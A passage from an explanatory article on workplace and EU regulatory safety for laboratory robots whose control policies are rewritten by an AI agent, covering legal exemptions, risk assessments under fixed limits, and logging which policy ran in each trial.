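| EU workplace law | Requires employers, including laboratories, to assess risks to their workers |
| OSHA rules | Cover employees of private laboratories, but public universities only in states with their own approved programs |

The exemption in the Machinery Regulation is narrow. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, also describes it as covering machinery specially designed for research and for temporary laboratory use. A rig built for one experiment and then taken apart would probably qualify, but a standard commercial arm probably would not, because its manufacturer didn't design it specially for research. A laboratory that runs a fleet of robots for years would have difficulty showing that their use is temporary.

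The AI Act's research exemption is broader and would probably cover a policy that exists only for an experiment. Whether the exemption applies is less certain when a company tests a future product outside the laboratory, because the Act has separate rules for tests in real-world conditions.

Students may have the least protection. OSHA's rules protect employees, so they generally don't cover a student who works on a robot for course credit. ISO 10218 doesn't cover the hazards of giving anyone other than working adults access to the robot. A university can still apply the same precautions to everyone in the room, and it would be hard to justify not doing so.

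### Can a risk assessment cover code that keeps changing?

*Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* describes a risk assessment as specific to a particular implementation of a robot system. ISO's definition of a robot application includes the task program, so an agent changes part of what the integrator assessed every time it rewrites the policy. At half an hour each, a person would need 43 hours to reassess the 86 ideas in ENPIRE's three-hour pin run.

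The main argument for keeping a single assessment is that it can cover the limits instead of the program. The assessor assumes the arm moves at the highest permitted speed, in the worst direction and with the heaviest permitted object. If people are safe under those conditions, they are also safe with any gentler policy, including one that no agent has written yet. In the separation example, the calculated distance would be enough for every policy that kept the arm at or below 0.5 m/s, as long as the stopping time also stayed within its limit.

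ENPIRE's fixed safety bounds could support a single assessment in this way only if they are reliable enough. Xiao and colleagues don't give a performance level for them. A limit that runs as ordinary software on the same workstation as the agent would be unlikely to reach performance level d.

However, new behavior can create hazards that limits on speed, force and position don't cover. ENPIRE's robot uses scissors to cut a zip tie. If the robot presses on someone with 10 newtons over a square centimeter, the pressure is 0.1 megapascals. The same force through a scissor tip of one square millimeter produces 100 times as much pressure. A policy that starts carrying the scissors point first could therefore be much more dangerous without exceeding any force limit. ISO similarly contrasts a small but hot metal bolt with a large but harmless box of tissues.

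People also adapt to how a robot usually moves. A technician who has seen the arm pause after every trial may learn to reach in during the pause. If the agent removes the pause overnight to save time, the technician's habit becomes dangerous even though the arm is no faster or stronger than before.

The argument for fixed limits is strongest when people can't enter while the motors have power. Inside a closed cell with a reliable gate switch, a new policy may break equipment but is very unlikely to hit anyone, though the assessment must still cover fire and flying objects. The objection is much harder to answer when people share the space, because the danger then depends on what the robot is holding and what people expect it to do.

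A laboratory can handle much of this by deciding in advance which changes require a new assessment. A new tool, a different material, a heavier object, a higher limit or a new way for people to reach the robot should require one. Changes to the training code that stay within existing limits usually should not. A person, not the agent, should decide whether a change needs one.

The laboratory should also record which policy ran in each trial. If someone were injured during a night of trials, an investigator would need to know which policy had been moving the arm. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to support a five-year log of safety software versions, but this log would not normally cover policies because they are not normally safety software.
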